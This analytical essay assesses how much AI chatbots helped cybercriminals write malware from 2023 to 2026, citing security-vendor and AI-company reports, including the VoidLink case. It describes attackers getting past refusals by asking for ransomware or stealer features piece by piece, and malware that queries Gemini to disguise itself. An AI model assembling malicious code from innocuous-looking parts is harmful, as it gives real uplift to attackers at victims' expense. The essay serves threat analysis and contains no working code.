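Malicious code from ChatGPT doesn't help a criminal who could have got the same thing elsewhere just as easily. The relevant measure is uplift, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it. To assess uplift, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks at the speed, scale and depth of attacks.

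Before ChatGPT, as Marcus Hutchins pointed out on MalwareTech, anyone could already find thousands of ready-made examples of malware through Google, and programmers on hacking forums offered to write more to order. ChatGPT's code therefore gave attackers extra help only if it was better, cheaper or easier to get working than the malware they could already get.

How much ChatGPT helps also depends on the attacker's skill. A novice who can't program needs a complete, working program or step-by-step teaching. Competent criminals, who can adapt other people's scripts and run a phishing campaign, mostly need to save time and fill gaps in their knowledge. Skilled malware developers can write everything themselves, so they gain only if the model is faster than they are or lets them attempt something that would normally take a team.

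### Tests from ChatGPT's early months

Hutchins told CyberScoop that he had developed malware for a decade and still needed three hours to get a working piece of code from ChatGPT, even in Python, which it handled relatively well. It produced a routine for encrypting files, which is one component of ransomware. When he tried to combine the routine with the other components, ChatGPT generally failed, sometimes by putting basic steps in the wrong order.

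Hutchins also asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who has them can often get into the victim's accounts. The program looked in the wrong folder on Hutchins's computer, was written for the wrong type of file and didn't account for Chrome's encryption. It also couldn't send anything to the attacker. Hutchins noticed these faults because he could read the code and knew how Chrome worked, but a novice wouldn't have known why the program failed.

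ChatGPT gave Hutchins almost no help and may have slowed him down, because he could usually find the same example faster on Google. But he was only one developer, and he wrote that describing malware to a chatbot in plain English was new to him, so he might have become quicker with practice.

The closest thing to a test with a novice is *ChatGPT happy to write ransomware, just really bad at it*, published by ThreatDown, a brand of the security company Malwarebytes. Its writer tried to make ransomware with ChatGPT, having never made any before and being unable to program in the language criminals mostly use for it. ChatGPT refused to write ransomware but did write most of its usual features one at a time, including encrypting the files, deleting the originals and leaving a ransom note.

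The writer never got a complete, working program. Many answers stopped partway through the code, and ChatGPT kept switching between two programming languages and dropping features it had already added. When the writer listed all the requirements in one request, ChatGPT gave no answer. The writer concluded that anyone experienced enough to join the pieces might as well write the program themselves. An ordinary novice would probably have done worse, since the writer worked in security and already knew what ransomware does. ChatGPT was more useful for teaching. It chose an encryption method that the writer couldn't have chosen, and explained the purpose of one feature better than the writer had.

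Recorded Future searched criminal forums and similar sources and found about 1,582 references to malicious code from ChatGPT. Most of the threads about ChatGPT-written malware seemed to be speculation, and Recorded Future thought most of the people posting were non-technical and hoping for tips from more experienced criminals.

Some of the shared code appeared to work. One member of the forum XSS posted a clipper, a program that waits for the victim to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's. Recorded Future's analysts thought the code performed a clipper's standard functions, and ChatGPT easily wrote them similar programs. This fits Hutchins's results, because a clipper is short and self-contained, whereas his cookie stealer depended on many details of another company's software.

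Recorded Future said that much of the code resembled code already available to the public, and expected most antivirus products to detect it. It still said ChatGPT was lowering the barrier to entry by giving examples and tutorials to people who "might not know where to start". Both can be true, because a beginner may find it much easier to ask a chatbot for an explanation than to search for one. But the beginner it cited was USDoD, whose script still had syntax problems. A programmer might fix these in minutes, but someone who had never written a script before might not be able to fix them at all.

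The best evidence that criminals used such code also comes from XSS. Several members said they had used the infostealer posted there as ChatGPT's work to help develop their own malware. Recorded Future doesn't say whether any of them infected anyone with that malware.

### The case for a larger effect

ChatGPT might still have helped attackers, despite the failure to produce advanced malware. TechTarget's *How hackers can abuse ChatGPT to create malware* reports that Check Point's Sergey Shykevich thought it could both bring in beginners and make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, agreed that less skilled attackers might now be able to generate dangerous code. But he thought existing tools were probably "more effective and safer from the attackers' point of view", presumably in part because using them didn't reveal the attackers'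 plans to OpenAI.

Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CyberScoop he was concerned instead that ChatGPT could guide people through an intrusion using existing free hacking tools, without any new malware. I find this the most convincing argument that ChatGPT helps novices, since the tools already work and the model only has to explain them. Neither Hutchins nor ThreatDown's writer tested it.

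The strongest case that ChatGPT could help competent criminals was in phishing. Recorded Future found none of the usual language mistakes in the emails ChatGPT wrote for it. Asaf Cidon, a computer scientist at Columbia University who advises an email security company, told CyberScoop that most email attacks involve no malware and try to trick people into giving up money or passwords. He expected ChatGPT to be extremely good at this and to reduce the cost.

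On MalwareTech, Hutchins dismissed ChatGPT's phishing email as boilerplate and noted that criminals could instead copy a real company's email, use Google Translate or pay a freelancer a small fee. But he conceded that automatic translators often get tone and formality wrong, which was why criminals paid people. ChatGPT could write fluent English for free, so it probably saved some of them that fee. Whether this led to many more victims is less clear. Lohn thought phishing was already so successful that better text might not make much difference.

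ChatGPT in early 2023 could give novices explanations and fragments of code, but probably not complex malware that worked. Competent criminals could use it to save some time and money on emails and short scripts, while skilled developers had little to gain from it.

### Was it "only a matter of time"?

CPR wrote in January 2023 that it was "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated criminals made better use of AI tools. The forums showed little sign of this for the rest of that year.

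*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a report by the security company Sophos, examined four cybercrime forums. Two had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos found only a few attempts to make malware with AI, and none looked novel or sophisticated. It also found script kiddies who couldn't understand the errors in their code. Users of the more professional forums mostly discussed what AI might do in future, while those on the lower-end forums shared their experiments.

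In *Hype vs. Reality*, David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro asked whether AI had disrupted the criminal underground as it had the technology industry, and answered "No". They found that malware developers used ChatGPT much as other programmers did, to produce code snippets faster. Yet they wrote that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal had been "tremendously lowered" and that people could start creating malware without knowing how to code.

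Their evidence for this second claim is thin. Their main example of a program supposedly written almost entirely by ChatGPT was a bot that inflated play counts on SoundCloud, a music site, but its seller had pieced it together from separate answers. Recorded Future had examined what may be the same bot in January and found only a basic request to the site.

By 2025, AI companies were finding more capable malicious users. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose users were developing password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. Many of their requests required deep knowledge of Windows. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so they asked for ordinary-looking components, which they probably assembled themselves. OpenAI found no evidence that they had gained capabilities they couldn't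 have got from public sources.

That finding doesn't rule out uplift, because OpenAI (2025) also observed that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and Anthropic's definition of uplift includes greater speed. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models add little, and it couldn't verify what these criminals did outside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, in which case no single company sees everything they gain.

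Attackers had also begun to use malware that queries a model while it runs. CPR had built a backdoor in 2022 that requested code from Codex. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. One program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used another, PROMPTSTEAL. A third, HONESTCUE, closely resembled CPR's backdoor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that it requested code from Gemini and then ran it.

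It isn't clear that these programs worked better than ordinary malware. Decipher's *Google* (2025) called the capabilities of PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL "still nascent". In 2023, Hutchins dismissed a similar proposal by the security company CyberArk to have ChatGPT repeatedly rewrite malware. He objected that the scheme would fail if ChatGPT detected and blocked it, and that criminals could already buy better services for disguising malware. Both objections seem to apply to PROMPTFLUX. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) emphasises more mundane gains in attackers' productivity when researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

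### VoidLink

Three years later, CPR's own researchers found the clearest confirmation of its forecast, a piece of malware called VoidLink. It targets Linux, the operating system on many cloud servers, and lets attackers who have broken into a server hide there and control it remotely. It has more than 30 plugins for tasks such as exploring the network. CPR at first thought a coordinated team had spent months on it.

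Then the developer accidentally left files on a server where anyone could read them. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes the files, which included source code and plans for three teams to work for more than 30 weeks. But CPR had watched VoidLink grow much faster than that. It concluded that an AI model had written the plans and almost all of the code, and that the "teams" were probably one person using TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

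Check Point Research gave the recovered plans to a model in the same environment, which produced code resembling VoidLink's. VoidLink's developer still had to set the goals, test the results and refine the plans. In ThreatDown's trial, ChatGPT couldn't handle a short list of features. That failure, like the ones Hutchins found, was due to a limit of the model at the time, which newer models have long since overcome.

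Elastic, another security company, found separate evidence of AI authorship in leaked code for the part that hides the malware. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes comments explaining things that no expert would need explained, and numbered rounds of fixes that looked like successive requests to a chatbot. The files also showed that someone had repeatedly tested the code on real systems, so Elastic concluded that a person and a model had worked together.

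The claim that this took less than a week needs more caution. Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, knew of victims from September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. It thinks those attacks used version 1.0 and CPR's documents describe version 2.0. CPR itself says the developer probably gave the model a small existing codebase to rewrite. The developer may therefore have spent the week on a new version of a working program. Producing 88,000 lines in a week would still be remarkable, even if the developer didn't start from nothing.

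Talos also qualifies the claim that VoidLink was ready to use, calling it a "near-production-ready proof of concept", although a group had already used it against technology and financial companies. The group didn't appear to use AI in the break-ins themselves. Talos couldn't rule out that the activity was part of an authorised security exercise.

In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) called VoidLink the first documented case of AI producing truly advanced malware that was ready to deploy. It also stated as fact that VoidLink had a single developer, which CPR had called only likely in January. CPR credits that developer with deep security knowledge, whereas Elastic thinks someone with moderate knowledge of Linux could now make this kind of malware with an AI model's help. On CPR's account, AI mainly let the developer do a team's work alone,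 while on Elastic's it also supplied expertise that normally takes years to acquire. Either way, AI helped VoidLink's developer far more than ChatGPT helped Hutchins.

CPR's forecast was therefore correct, though it gave no date and was vague enough that it would have been hard to prove wrong. CPR took almost three years to find a case it considered truly advanced. In its January 2026 report, CPR wrote that the clearest evidence until then had mostly involved less sophisticated operations and had not "meaningfully raised the risk beyond regular attacks". Those operations would include the scripts CPR reported in January 2023.

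### Beginners with working malware

The evidence from early 2023 had not included a beginner with working malware, but in 2025 Anthropic found such a case, or something close to it. A hacker had used Claude to develop several versions of ransomware and sold them on dark-web forums for $400 to $1,200, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic believed this person could not have implemented or fixed core components, including the encryption, without Claude. Claude therefore helped the seller a lot, but it probably helped the buyers much less, since they could already get ransomware from other criminals.

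Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

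These figures suggest that low skill holds attackers back less than it did. They don't measure how many attacks succeeded, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The researchers also chose accounts whose activities Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample may not be typical.

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic went further, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one example, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14 of them. The attacks in the report mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but AI did work that had previously needed a team. Anthropic deliberately selected its most notable cases, and the report doesn't establish what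 the activist could have done without Claude. Still, the AI in these attacks did far more than the earlier chatbot, which couldn't finish a cookie stealer. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes the change as AI going "from assistant to operator".

### What the forums could not show

Forum posts remained a poor guide to what the best attackers were doing. In its March 2026 digest, Check Point Research found that most forum users still asked models for malware as if typing into a search engine. More capable criminals left far fewer traces on the forums. CPR learned how VoidLink's developer worked only because of the exposed files, since the finished malware showed no sign of AI involvement.

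The evidence from 2023 is also limited to what people chose to post, which was all that Recorded Future and Sophos could count. 0x27 and Pain started threads because they wanted an audience, but a skilled criminal who was quietly using ChatGPT to fix bugs would have had no reason to announce it. We therefore can't tell from the three threads CPR found how many skilled criminals were using ChatGPT, or how much time it saved them.

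Criminals probably didn't use ChatGPT to write anything like VoidLink unnoticed in early 2023. Hutchins's and ThreatDown's tests didn't depend on criminals posting about their work, and in both, the model lost track when asked to combine a handful of components. Skilled criminals might have got better results with practice, but they would still have had to design and assemble any large program themselves.
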